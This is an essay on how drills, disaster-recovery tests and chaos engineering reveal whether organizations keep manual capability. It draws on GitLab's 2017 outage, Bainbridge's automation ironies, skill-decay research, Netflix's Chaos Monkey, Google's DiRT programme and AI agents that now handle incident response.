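# Drills, disaster-recovery tests and chaos engineering as checks on retained manual capability

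## What a fallback test checks and how competence is lost unnoticed

Organizations that hand work to machines usually keep some way to carry on when the machines fail. A hospital keeps paper forms, an airline trains its pilots to fly by hand, and a software company keeps copies of its data. Drills, disaster-recovery tests and chaos engineering (controlled experiments in which engineers deliberately cause software failures, often in live service) test whether these arrangements work. They can also show whether staff who no longer do a job every day could still do it.

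On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts code for software developers, accidentally deleted the main database while trying to repair the standby. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (GitLab, 2017) describes the company's four ways of recovering the data. The storage space for the daily backups was empty because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. The mail server had rejected the emails that reported the error. Nobody had switched on disk snapshots for the database servers, because staff assumed the other backups were enough. Engineers had just wiped the standby as part of the repair. Most of the data survived because an engineer had happened to take a snapshot about six hours earlier, for unrelated work. Copying it back took around 18 hours, and GitLab still lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments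 and 700 new user accounts. GitLab said nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

A person who is slowly losing a skill produces no error message, unlike the backup program, which produced one that nobody received.

A *fallback* is what an organization relies on when its usual system is unavailable or when it no longer trusts that system. *Manual capability* is the ability of the people available to do the work without the usual automation, to a stated standard, speed and volume. *Unaided performance* is how well people do a task once they no longer have the automation or AI, which is narrower and easier to measure. An employee may perform superbly unaided while her organization has almost no manual capability, because she is the only one left who can do the work.

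### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes competence. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control variables such as flow and temperature. Her argument begins with designers, who automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining tasks are mainly to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

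Taking over manually requires skills that operators used to maintain through routine work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice's output swings above and below the target. The experienced operator is better at timing corrections and judging their size, but these refinements deteriorate especially quickly without use. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore be a novice again. He also has more trouble diagnosing problems, because he cannot easily tell whether they come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction.

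Knowledge also deteriorates without use. People retrieve best what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now, and this knowledge is short-lived. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, time that an operator responding to an alarm does not have.

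Because the machine handles the ordinary cases, a rusty operator cannot warm up on them and has to take over when something is already wrong. Taking over then requires unusual actions and an operator with more skill and less workload than average. Monitoring the machine is poor preparation for this. Even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it, and an operator required to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

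Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on monitors who had once been manual operators, "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, a test that the veterans pass is weak evidence about their replacements. She also pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

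Bainbridge assumed that designers had not thought the problem through. Gan and Gan (2026), an economist and an AI safety researcher, have since argued in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that foresight may not be enough. In their model, an organization knows that skills fade and still lets them go, because the better its automatic checker becomes, the less extra human skill adds while the checker is working. In their numerical illustration, with human help, the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors and the weakest catches 86.8 percent. But the organization with the best checker stops routine practice. When its checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent at the organization with the weakest checker. These figures depend on the settings chosen for the model, so their direction matters more than their exact values. In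 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks largely on their own.

### Which skills fade fastest

Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning. The measurements come from research on skill retention, which usually starts from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues of 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews their figures, which are in standard deviations. A loss of one standard deviation would take a person from the middle of a group to roughly the bottom sixth. People had lost almost nothing within a day of training, but they had lost 1.40 after more than a year without practice. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions,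 than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy declined far more than speed (1.02 against 0.33).

A drill that measures only speed can miss a decline in accuracy, because a team could finish almost as fast as ever while making many more mistakes. As Tatel points out, people also slow down to be careful or sacrifice accuracy by hurrying, so a test that records only speed or only accuracy can overstate or understate their skill.

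The exact figures are less certain. About half of the 1998 results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2 percent from gaps of more than a year, so the 1.40 rests on something like four results. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) covered only training relevant to organizations and found a smaller average loss, 0.38, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. The journal version of Tatel's analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports, including many more with long gaps. It estimates that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. These estimates cover only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. A lawyer's ability to review a contract could well decline faster, given what Arthur and colleagues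 found about cognitive tasks. Airline pilots also retain manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires, according to simulator research that Gan and Gan cite.

People relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, as the psychologist Swift and other early experimenters found. In a 1906 study, one of the earliest Tatel describes, Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) found that novices who did not practise after their initial training lost skill faster than those who did, and faster than people with some experience. So a lapsed expert and a recruit might fail the same test today, but the expert may still be the better reserve because they may be only weeks from competence.

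### Five things a fallback needs

A fallback needs working equipment, usable procedures, people with the necessary skill, enough of those people for the volume of work, and someone with the authority to order the switch. A test can confirm any one of these without checking the others.

GitLab loaded a snapshot of its live database into a test environment every day, so it knew that snapshots could be loaded. It had not established how long copying the data back would take, and the test environment's slow disks accounted for most of the 18-hour recovery. GitLab's written instructions also did not make clear that the program for rebuilding the standby database waits silently until the main database starts sending data. An engineer suspected that leftover files were the problem and tried to delete them, but did so on the wrong machine.

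Procedures can also be lost along with the system they are meant to replace. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises firms to keep their incident plans offline or on paper, SC Magazine UK reports. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, went further in October 2025 and told every organization to plan for operating without technology (Griffin, 2025, *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief*).

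Testers can easily overlook whether there are enough skilled staff, because skill is much easier to demonstrate. For example, an insurer might use software that settles 4,000 claims a day and still employ three former assessors who can each settle 40 a day by hand. A drill in which each assessor settled one claim perfectly would confirm their skill, but the insurer could still handle only 120 claims a day without the software, 3 percent of its usual volume.

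Drills tend not to test authority because they often open with an announcement that the system is down. In a real failure, the system may be partly working, or running but giving wrong results, and somebody has to decide to stop using it. If the night supervisor does not know whether she may make that decision, the fallback will start hours late even if the other four requirements are met.

The terminology can obscure what a fallback test checks. The US government's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, by Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), uses "test" for systems, "training" for teaching people their roles, and "exercise" for simulated emergencies that try out a plan, but notes that many organizations use the words interchangeably. It also describes a rule requiring federal agencies to conduct "exercises or tests" of their contingency plans at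 least once a year. Under that wording, an agency could apparently comply every year by testing only its systems.

### Kinds of test, from paper to live service

| Test | What takes place | What a good result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Someone reads the plan and checks its steps and contacts | The procedure exists and is current | Whether anyone can carry it out |
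| Tabletop exercise | Participants say what they would do in a scenario | People know their roles and who decides | Equipment, skill, volume |
| Simulator session | People work on an artificial copy of the system | Skill at the faults the designers included | Real equipment, staffing on an ordinary day |
| Announced drill | People carry out the procedure at a time they know | Equipment, procedure, and skill after preparation | Skill without preparation; often the decision to switch |
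| Unannounced exercise | People do the same without warning of the time or content | Skill and staffing as they stand that day | Full volume, long outages |
| Live switch-over | The fallback carries the real work | All the requirements it exercises, at that load and for that long | Peak loads, longer outages, rarer faults |

Cost leads organizations to choose the formats at the top of this table. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) says that nobody can consider a plan reliable until an exercise has shown it to be workable. It also says that many mostly choose tabletop exercises because they are cheaper, simpler and quicker to arrange. A tabletop exercise can expose a confused chain of command in an afternoon, but it involves no equipment or manual work, so it offers almost no evidence about whether anyone can still do the job.

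Announced drills can overstate how much skill staff have retained. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, advises in *Exercise Descriptions* that staff should already know the plans and have trained in the procedures before a drill. This makes sense for teaching, but it means the drill partly measures the effect of a recent refresher, when the organization wanted to know what its staff could do after months without one. *Procedural skill retention and decay* raises the same problem with research studies, many of which mix what people retained with what they relearned on the spot. An unannounced exercise avoids the problem, provided that someone records the first attempt.

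The table is ordered by closeness to a real outage, which is not quite the same as usefulness. A simulator can present emergencies too dangerous to cause on purpose, although, as Bainbridge noted, it cannot present faults that nobody has thought of. *Failover*, the switch from a failed system to a standby system, is often automatic, so a company can fail over in live service every week and learn nothing about manual capability.

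### What "in time" means

Any of these tests, whether in a software company or a reactor control room, should reveal a loss of capability while there is still time to rebuild it. Whether it does depends on how fast the capability declines, how long the organization waits between tests, and the *rebuild time*, which runs from the start of retraining or hiring until the new capability can be used.

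Suppose a team falls below its required standard eight months after it stops practising, retraining takes four months, and the organization tests the team once a year. If practice stops just after a test, the team is below standard from month eight, the organization discovers this at the next test in month twelve, and retraining brings the team back to standard in month sixteen. The organization therefore can't rely on its fallback for eight months, even though it never missed a test.

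Testing every three months helps less than expected if the test records only pass or fail. The team passes in months three and six, fails in month nine, and recovers in month thirteen. A quarterly test that recorded error rates might show the decline as early as month three, and retraining that began then would finish in month seven, before the team fell below standard. The test would need enough cases to distinguish a decline from a bad day.

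Rebuild time is the easiest quantity to dismiss in a plan, and planners usually do so by saying they will retrain staff if the need arises. Gan and Gan argue that a promise to retrain is not a reserve, because training that starts when the system fails cannot protect decisions made before the training takes effect. They calculate that if an organization loses a tenth of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to count, it has to start with about 37 percent more capability than its minimum. An organization that meets such a condition and the other requirements of a fallback has what can be called *reversible delegation*, meaning that it could end the arrangement and have people, or another system, take over the work at an acceptable standard within a stated time.

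An organisation can also lose competence suddenly when staff leave, whereas forgetting is gradual and regular tests can track it. If two of the insurer's three assessors retire in the same month, the drill they passed in the spring is no longer evidence of what the team can do, and the rebuild time becomes the time it takes to train a recruit from the beginning.

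## Netflix: causing failures in live software on purpose

An organization that tests its fallback once a year can go months without noticing that the fallback has stopped working. Netflix, the video-streaming company, cut that delay to hours for one kind of failure, the loss of a server. Around 2010 its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen Netflix servers while customers are using them.

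Netflix had moved to servers rented from Amazon, which were less dependable than the ones it was used to. In TechHQ's *How Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering*, Netflix engineer Ali Basiri recalled that a server might last days or weeks instead of months or years. It could also disappear in the middle of the night, when engineers took longer to respond. A service that runs on several servers can survive the loss of one, but only if its programmers planned for that, and under Netflix's culture nobody could require them to. The company decided to cause failures early, on purpose, according to a statement quoted in OStatic's *Netflix Upgrades its Powerful "Chaos Monkey" Open Cloud Utility*. A programmer whose service collapsed whenever one server died would now find out on a weekday, with colleagues around to help.

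When Netflix released the source code, ITPro reported that the shutdowns took place between 9am and 3pm, Monday to Friday. Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, wrote in ACM Queue in 2013 that the program selected servers to shut down once an hour, and that each team could change the odds for its own service or opt out. Staff therefore knew the hours when a shutdown could happen, but not exactly when it would happen or which server it would affect.

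In a blog post, *The Netflix Simian Army*, Netflix (2011) compared causing failures on purpose to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon to check whether the spare has air in it, whether you have the tools, and whether you remember how to change a wheel. The comparison is slightly misleading, because Netflix wanted its software to recover without help, so that nobody would notice a server failing at 3am on a Sunday. In effect, its engineers used the drill to automate recovery, which leaves the people running the software no reason to remember how to do it by hand.

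Switching off servers on purpose succeeded in changing how Netflix's programmers worked. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all Netflix engineers came to design routinely for the loss of a server. In 2011, a failure at Amazon lasting several days took down a number of large websites but not Netflix, as the programmer Atwood pointed out in *Working with the Chaos Monkey*. But on Christmas Eve 2012, trouble with Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests across servers, caused a significant Netflix outage. Switching off single servers could not have prepared the company for this kind of failure.

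### A chaos experiment, step by step

A server that stops working is easy to handle because the others can take over its work. A server that responds slowly or with errors causes subtler problems. Hochstein (2018), an engineer on the team, said in the talk *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that Netflix had a tool for creating delays, but it was too dangerous to use. The team needed a way to limit any harm to a few customers and to tell whether it had occurred.

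Netflix measures normal service by counting how many people successfully start a video each second. The number rises and falls predictably over the day, so engineers can compare it with the figure for the same hour a week earlier. An experiment then tests a stated expectation, usually that a particular failure will not change this number.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform Netflix built to run such tests. Its main example is the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, people should still be able to watch, although they will lose their place.

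1. An engineer asks the platform to make calls to the bookmarks service fail, and states the expected result: viewers will start as many videos as usual.
2. The platform makes two small copies of the group of servers that normally calls the bookmarks service. In the example this group has 180 servers, and each copy has two.
3. It randomly assigns 1 percent of active users to an experimental group and another 1 percent to a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own copy.
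4. Every call to the bookmarks service from the experimental group returns an error. The control group's calls go through normally.
5. A monitoring program counts successful and failed video starts in both groups and reports them every second. (Netflix's ordinary monitoring data were about five minutes old.) If the experimental group suffers too much, the platform stops the experiment.
6. Afterwards, a statistical program compares the groups on video starts, and the two sets of servers on measures such as errors, response times and processor use.

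The control group gets its own copy instead of staying on the original servers. Both copies are then new and equally small, so a difference between them probably comes from the injected fault.

### From a slow service to its cause

One of the platform's results came from a delay. Netflix wraps many calls between services in code that limits how long the caller waits and, if no answer comes, supplies a fallback such as a list of popular films instead of personal recommendations. By default the wrapper has ten threads, and each call occupies one until it gets an answer or times out.

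The experimenters added about 900 milliseconds to calls through one wrapper. Suppose that a call normally took 50 milliseconds and that 100 calls arrived every second. Ten threads could normally handle 200 calls a second, twice the number arriving. With the delay, each call would take 950 milliseconds and the same threads could handle only about ten a second, so roughly nine calls in ten would arrive when every thread was busy.

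The number of rejected calls rose in the experimental group. The wrapper returned its fallback for those calls, then for a while stopped calling the slow service and gave everybody the fallback. The engineers traced this to the wrapper's time limit, which was too long for so few threads and much longer than even the slowest 1 percent of ordinary calls needed. They recommended a shorter limit. In the illustration, a limit of 100 milliseconds would mean that a slow call held a thread for at most a tenth of a second, so ten threads could keep up with all 100 calls.

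Neither setting would have looked wrong by itself. Basiri and colleagues report several other badly set time limits, and fallbacks that showed a service was more important to the business than its owners had intended. They give no total, so it is hard to judge how common such faults were.

A fallback can also make things worse. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017), in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, give an example in which service A calls B, which calls C. C becomes overloaded and starts returning errors, B's fallback does not work, and A falls back to calling C directly. This adds to the load on C and brings down the whole system.

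### Limits on the harm

Experiments on paying customers need safeguards. Netflix's platform ran them only on weekdays between 9am and 5pm. Experiments running at the same time could together affect no more than 5 percent of traffic in any of the company's three regions, and none could run while engineers were moving traffic out of a troubled region. Slides from a Netflix talk at QCon New York also list restrictions around holidays and an automatic end to the experiment if the control group has too many errors or the monitoring crashes.

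These precautions were reasonable. In a short book on the method, published by O'Reilly in 2017, Netflix's engineers admit that some experiments spread to more users than planned and needed an emergency stop. They also recall that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source for coolant pumps. They advise causing only failures that the system should survive, and repairing known weaknesses first.

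The automatic stop was hard to tune. A single faulty television that kept retrying could push up a group's error count, so the team had to raise the threshold substantially. A fault that affected only one rare brand of television could go unnoticed, because few people in the experiment would own one.

The platform could also imitate only some kinds of failure. In one experiment it made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them, which the experiment had not imitated.

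Each safeguard also limits what a good result shows. The experiments took place when staff were at their desks and no region was in trouble, so they are weak evidence of what would happen on a holiday night when something else has already broken. A company would depend most on its people in those conditions.

### What this shows about the engineers

These deliberate failures test equipment thoroughly but test people mainly by accident. If automatic recovery works, no engineer has to act. If it fails, the platform usually ends the experiment and someone studies the graphs. Engineers practise restoring a live service only when the problem continues after the experiment ends, or when Chaos Monkey causes a failure that the service cannot handle.

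Engineers get less of this practice as the software improves. Suppose Chaos Monkey shuts down 1,000 servers a month and ten engineers take turns answering alarms. If 2 percent of the shutdowns cause trouble, each engineer handles two incidents a month. If the teams improve their services until only one shutdown in 10,000 causes trouble, each engineer will wait an average of more than eight years between incidents. This is Bainbridge's irony again, but here Netflix's testing programme brought it about.

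Handling a fiftieth dead server may teach an engineer little, and the time may be better spent elsewhere. How much engineers lose by not doing it depends on whether routine incidents prepare them for strange ones. Lorin Hochstein, who wrote the second version of Chaos Monkey, seems to think they do. In an interview with Stiefel in *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, he says that when he is in charge of an incident, he is glad to see engineers he has worked with several times before. Incidents are much harder when they involve people whose service rarely breaks. This is one experienced man's impression, and critical services may get better engineers, but it is what Bainbridge would predict.

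Hochstein also thinks Chaos Monkey has largely served its purpose, since programmers have learned the lesson and it now mainly catches backsliding. He moved to the team that handled real incidents because he found them more interesting than injected ones. Chaos experiments usually break one thing at a time, whereas real incidents tend to combine several faults. In his view, once a system is reliable enough, its large failures start with either an attempt to fix a smaller problem or a mechanism meant to improve reliability. Engineers at such a company would see fewer but odder incidents.

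Defenders of chaos engineering answer that people learn from designing experiments and interpreting the results. Nora Jones, who worked on Netflix's platform, argues in *Rethinking How the Industry Approaches Chaos Engineering* that the main purpose is to correct what people believe about their system and to spread expertise. She says most of this happens in the work before and after an experiment, which companies neglect. She and her colleague Casey Rosenthal said at All Day DevOps that a team may learn so much while preparing an experiment that it no longer needs to run it.

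Predicting what will happen when bookmarks fail requires the working knowledge that Bainbridge said people lose when they stop controlling a plant themselves. The experiment then shows whether the prediction was right. Some Netflix engineers found mismatched time limits just by looking at the settings that the platform's builders had collected.

But few people at Netflix got this practice. The company first invited teams to design their own experiments, and few did so regularly, even when the platform's builders went to advise them. The builders then wrote software to generate the experiments automatically. Members of the central team still had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which they found slow and tedious, so a small group of specialists did most of the learning. An engineer learns about the system by interpreting a graph, but doesn't get practice at finding an unknown fault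 quickly while customers complain.

Netflix rehearsed some human work. Once a month it acted as if an entire Amazon region had failed and moved the traffic to other regions. Its engineers also order this switch in real emergencies. It is worth rehearsing because standby systems at exchanges and payment networks have failed to take over. The *Chaos Engineering* book also suggests testing whether engineers know what to do if their chat application fails during an outage. Google goes further and removes staff as well as machines in its disaster tests.

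### AI agents that run the experiments and make the repairs

By early 2025, ordinary software could run a planned experiment without help, but people still had to design it and improve the system afterwards. In *Fully Automating Chaos Engineering with Large Language Models*, Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025) present ChaosEater, a program that uses language models to define what the system must withstand, write the experiment and then debug the system. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025), an account of the same program, argues that this work is laborious and demands expertise in several fields, so automating it should let anyone build resilient software cheaply. This is a problem for Jones's argument, because ChaosEater takes over the work from which she thinks people learn most.

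AI agents are also taking over repairs, a field software companies call site reliability engineering. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that by December 2026 such agents were helping smaller teams find the causes of failures. At Amazon, the team behind the coding assistant Kiro uses one to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when answers from an AI model were stalling halfway. In under 14 minutes, the agent had written a diagnosis, ruled out the competing explanations and recommended what to do, and the engineer on call then read it, made a decision and typed one sentence.

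That engineer practised judging a diagnosis but not making one. The agent also runs on Kiro's command-line tool, and the team is responsible for the path that carries the tool's requests to the AI models. If that path failed completely, the agent would stop working along with the service, unless it has another route to the models.

Engineers at AI companies already face this problem. Alex Palcuie works on keeping Anthropic's model Claude running and has to repair it without its help when it goes down, according to the description of his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. He considers the model superhuman at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with cause.

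*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested leading repair agents on 90 problems by injecting faults into a live system. The agents' performance differed by up to 40 percent between kinds of failure. The harder *SRE-Marathon* (2026) injected faults continuously, as they would occur in a real service. Agents often located a fault but seldom repaired it in time as the load increased. Models are improving quickly, so both results may soon be out of date.

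Better agents would leave people with even less practice, though. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the engineer Boris Tane to put agents on call first and have them wake a human only for something truly new. People would then handle only the hardest cases. Hochstein adds that the agents are themselves extremely complex software.

Google's *AI in SRE* recommends the opposite response. It calls artificially preserving manual repair skills "counterproductive" where those skills cannot keep up with the scale of the systems, and recommends that engineers move to more abstract work. This seems right for repairs that no human could carry out fast enough, but less convincing for diagnosis, because somebody has to notice when the agent is wrong.

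In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk that applies Bainbridge to software, Reed describes an incident during which engineers asked an AI to translate a small piece of code into Go, a programming language they did not know. The author of the original service had left. The engineers could not review the translation properly, and it caused a second incident. Reed estimates that it all took two to three times as long as it would have otherwise. He recommends simulations and game days, scheduled exercises in which a team deals with failures caused on purpose.

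Engineers have also begun to inject faults into AI agents. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to single agents, and *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that disrupts the messages between agents and their calls to models and other software. People still have to read the tool's records themselves, although its developers plan to automate some of that work. A company could treat its repair agent the way Netflix treated its servers, by switching it off on a weekday morning, injecting a fault that can harm only a few customers, and timing how long the engineers take to find the cause.

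## Google: disaster tests that remove systems and people

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) leaves repairs to staff, whereas Netflix's platform usually ended an experiment before an engineer had to repair anything. Sometimes the testers forbid the person who knows most about the repair to help. O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* traces the programme to 2006, when Google's site reliability engineers started running role-playing exercises about catastrophes.

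Most of the public record comes from Kripa Krishnan, who took over DiRT a year later and ran it for many years. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes an annual event that lasts several days and occupies hundreds of engineers and operations staff. At first it covered only the services customers use, but by 2012 it also covered departments such as finance, security and human resources.

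### How Google runs a test

A technical team designs the major tests, reviews those that other teams write for themselves, and causes the larger outages. A second team handles the schedule. A storyteller invents the disaster, which has ranged from an earthquake to a zombie attack. During the event, the storyteller and both teams sit in a command centre.

Business Insider reported after interviewing Krishnan that the testers act without warning. But hundreds of people help with the event, so staff probably know it is coming, and a conscientious engineer could reread the manual the week before. Staff also know when they are in an exercise. *Failure Is Not an Option* (Haney, 2015), a Google engineer's workshop notes, says that staff must clearly label messages about the exercise, treat a simulated emergency like a real one, and put real emergencies first.

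Google's disaster tests use a fictional disaster but often do real damage. In one year's event, Google took down several clusters of servers, network hubs and offices without notice. In other tests, someone puts corrupt data into a system to see how long the staff take to find it, or an engineer just talks through what he would do.

Haney's rules also forbid any effect on outside users, though Krishnan admits that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue. Treynor (2020), in *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*, explains that live tests use spare capacity and stop before Google needs it again. This pushes tests towards quiet hours, when they may show little. Krishnan told Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse*, about a test meant to disrupt network traffic. Her team had picked a time with almost no traffic, and nobody noticed.

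Every test needs a plan for undoing it, and that plan can fail. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, users inside and outside the company could not reach key systems. The engineers called off the test and tried to restore the permissions, but this failed because nobody had tested the reversal procedure. They restored all access within an hour using another method, which they had tested. Google now requires engineers to test the reversal procedure before a large exercise.

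Sometimes it isn't clear whether to stop a test. During a big network test, a popular app slowed down, and aborting at that point would also have been dangerous. Staff in the command centre took 15 minutes, amid shouting and tears, to establish that the test hadn't caused the slowdown.

### The earthquake

Google worked up to its earthquake test with an exercise that took down the servers holding its source code. Google found several critical functions that relied on those servers and had no copy elsewhere. After engineers fixed these, the testers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by shutting down a data centre there that ran many internal systems.

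To escape the outage, some teams tried to move their services onto their office workstations. These failovers all failed, because Google's Mountain View headquarters is in the same area and the testers had therefore disconnected it too. Losing the data centre also broke the sign-in systems in ways few people had expected, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

Offices elsewhere in the world now had to watch critical services around the clock. Some had the necessary expertise, but the setting that redirected alerts to them depended on a system that the "earthquake" had hit. Another system, which tracked approvals for internal business, switched to its standby successfully but was useless because all the important approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could name other approvers.

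Krishnan says that Google fixed several of these problems before the next test, but does not say which. *Disaster Planning*, by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, describes a later exercise in which engineers practised using emergency credentials to get into Google's networks while the normal access controls were down. That practice would help in a similar lockout, whether or not the earthquake prompted the exercise.

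Krishnan says the engineers had no way to work, so they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes. Haney places the rush in the source-code test, which began at 6pm, half an hour before the cafes opened. The public evidence about DiRT consists largely of stories like this one, told by people who ran the tests or worked at Google.

Google simulated another Bay Area earthquake in 2019. This time the testers asked who would come to work if employees had to look after their families and homes, and how engineers elsewhere would take control if the local teams could not hand it over. Robinson and colleagues list these questions but do not report the answers.

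### Telephones and diesel

Google had a written plan for emergency communications and assumed that people would follow it. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan and tried to join, but the line could hold only 40. On a later call, someone put the line on hold, which played music to everyone else, and nobody knew how to remove that caller.

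Google had also bought satellite phones for its top engineers and executives, but none of them used the phones when the testers simulated an earthquake. Some couldn't find theirs or hadn't charged it, and others would have had to climb onto the roof for a signal. Krishnan told Business Insider that without the test Google would have kept investing in the phones.

Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a data centre. The staff had to buy a lot of diesel for the generators without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff didn't know where to find it, so one employee offered to put the whole six-figure bill on his own credit card. Krishnan later told Business Insider, apparently about the same exercise, that the testers added a bigger flood and then a fire. The staff responded by asking local people for donations and loans of equipment.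 They kept the site running but never called the person who could release the money.

They kept the site running but failed on the procedure. I would count the test as a failure, because they were lucky to have someone with such a high credit limit, and few night shifts would.

 Krishnan is more relaxed about improvisation: she wants people to practise until they have the right concepts, and then trusts them to "wing it".

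In a 2025 episode of a Google podcast, *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, Pellerzi, an engineer who builds the company's data centres, describes a site that refuelled after maintenance as if it were an emergency. Staff had calculated how often they would need a tanker but had left out the time it takes to unload one. A tanker holds about 7,200 gallons and pumps at most 300 a minute, so unloading takes at least 24 minutes, plus the time to get the driver through security and connect a hose. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this, since participants would have used the same calculation.

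### Declaring people unreachable

DiRT's testers keep key staff, experts and leaders out of some exercises. This tests whether their colleagues can manage without them, which a machine failover cannot test. Unlike a standby server, which has the same software and data as the server that failed, a deputy knows only what the expert has explained, written down or let her do.

Suppose only one of a team's six engineers knows that a restored database will reject every login until somebody renews a certificate. If she takes part in the drill, she renews it without comment and the team passes. If the testers tell her to stay silent, the other five have to find the step in the instructions or work it out, and if they can't, Google learns that it has been relying on one person. A pass is less informative, because one of the five may also have known the step. The testers would have to remove that engineer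 too to test the other four.

Robinson and colleagues recommend such tests because response teams often rely on people who know the organization well instead of on set procedures. But the published results are mostly about problems of authority, such as the missing approvers in Mountain View. None of these accounts describes a team that could not do the work after losing its technical expert, so it is hard to tell how often these tests uncover knowledge that only one person has.

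Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012 and made Google employees unavailable without any tester selecting them. Google's equipment held up well, Krishnan told Claburn, but employees faced flooded homes, family emergencies, and power and internet outages. Some didn't have the information they needed to contact others, and employees' worries overwhelmed the incident managers. Six years of exercises had not closed these gaps. In a later exercise, testers bombarded incident managers with messages from imaginary stranded colleagues asking about flights and expenses. To Krishnan's surprise, the managers organized themselves and handled the messages.

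### A test from the other side

A sidebar to Krishnan's article, by Tom Limoncelli, who worked in Google's New York office, describes a test from the perspective of an engineer who has to respond to it. Limoncelli fictionalized the details, so the sidebar is better evidence of how a test works than of what any particular test found.

A colleague called Mary phones the on-call engineer and asks him to restore a database from its backups onto a copy of the service. He finds the instructions quickly, but one of the commands no longer works as written. The database has also outgrown the temporary storage since the procedure was written. Mary files a report on each problem, and he corrects the instructions while the restore is still running.

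That afternoon a data centre in Georgia disappears from the network, and the software moves its traffic to three others without his help. Mary then tells him to pretend that the European data centre is closing for maintenance, since his service should survive two losses at once. He shuts the service down there by hand. Responses slow but stay just within the permitted limit, so he passes. He files a report anyway because the margin is uncomfortably small.

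### From a finding to a repair

Limoncelli says the reports carry a tag for that year's DiRT, and various people monitor everything with the tag over the following months. Haney, describing the same process, says the organizing DiRT team collects the results and follows up with each team until that team has fixed the problem. Robinson and colleagues call an exercise "merely entertainment" if nobody implements its lessons, and say that every action needs a named owner.

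Google also tracks services it already knows would fail a test. Their owners can exempt them so that testers don't cause an outage to confirm a known fault, but an exemption counts as a failure. No service can be exempted for being reliable. Krishnan said in 2013 that hardly any applications still needed an exemption. That is encouraging, but Google has not published how many problems DiRT finds each year or what share its teams fix.

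### Finding faults and measuring skill

This system suits faults that somebody can fix and close. An engineer who corrects a manual has solved the problem until the software changes again. But skill fades without practice, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge when they write that "incident response isn't like riding a bicycle", so a team that restored a database last year may struggle this year even though every report is closed.

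To detect a decline, Google would have to compare similar tasks over time. DiRT makes this difficult because its organizers want new scenarios. Haney considers a test successful if it finds a weakness, and he advises rethinking the test if everything goes well. If a restore takes 40 minutes one year and 70 the next, the engineers may have become slower, but the database may also have doubled in size, or a newcomer may have been on call. Robinson and colleagues recommend timing each stage of a response, which would help if Google repeated comparable tests and counted mistakes as well.

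Real failures have given better evidence about manual work. *Emergency Response* describes a bug that made Google's automation wipe the machines at its small server sites worldwide. Engineers switched off the automation, moved the traffic to larger sites within an hour, and then reinstalled the machines through a largely manual process in which three groups each handled one step. They restored most of the capacity within three days. The engineers could clearly still do this work by hand on many machines, although this was more than a decade ago.

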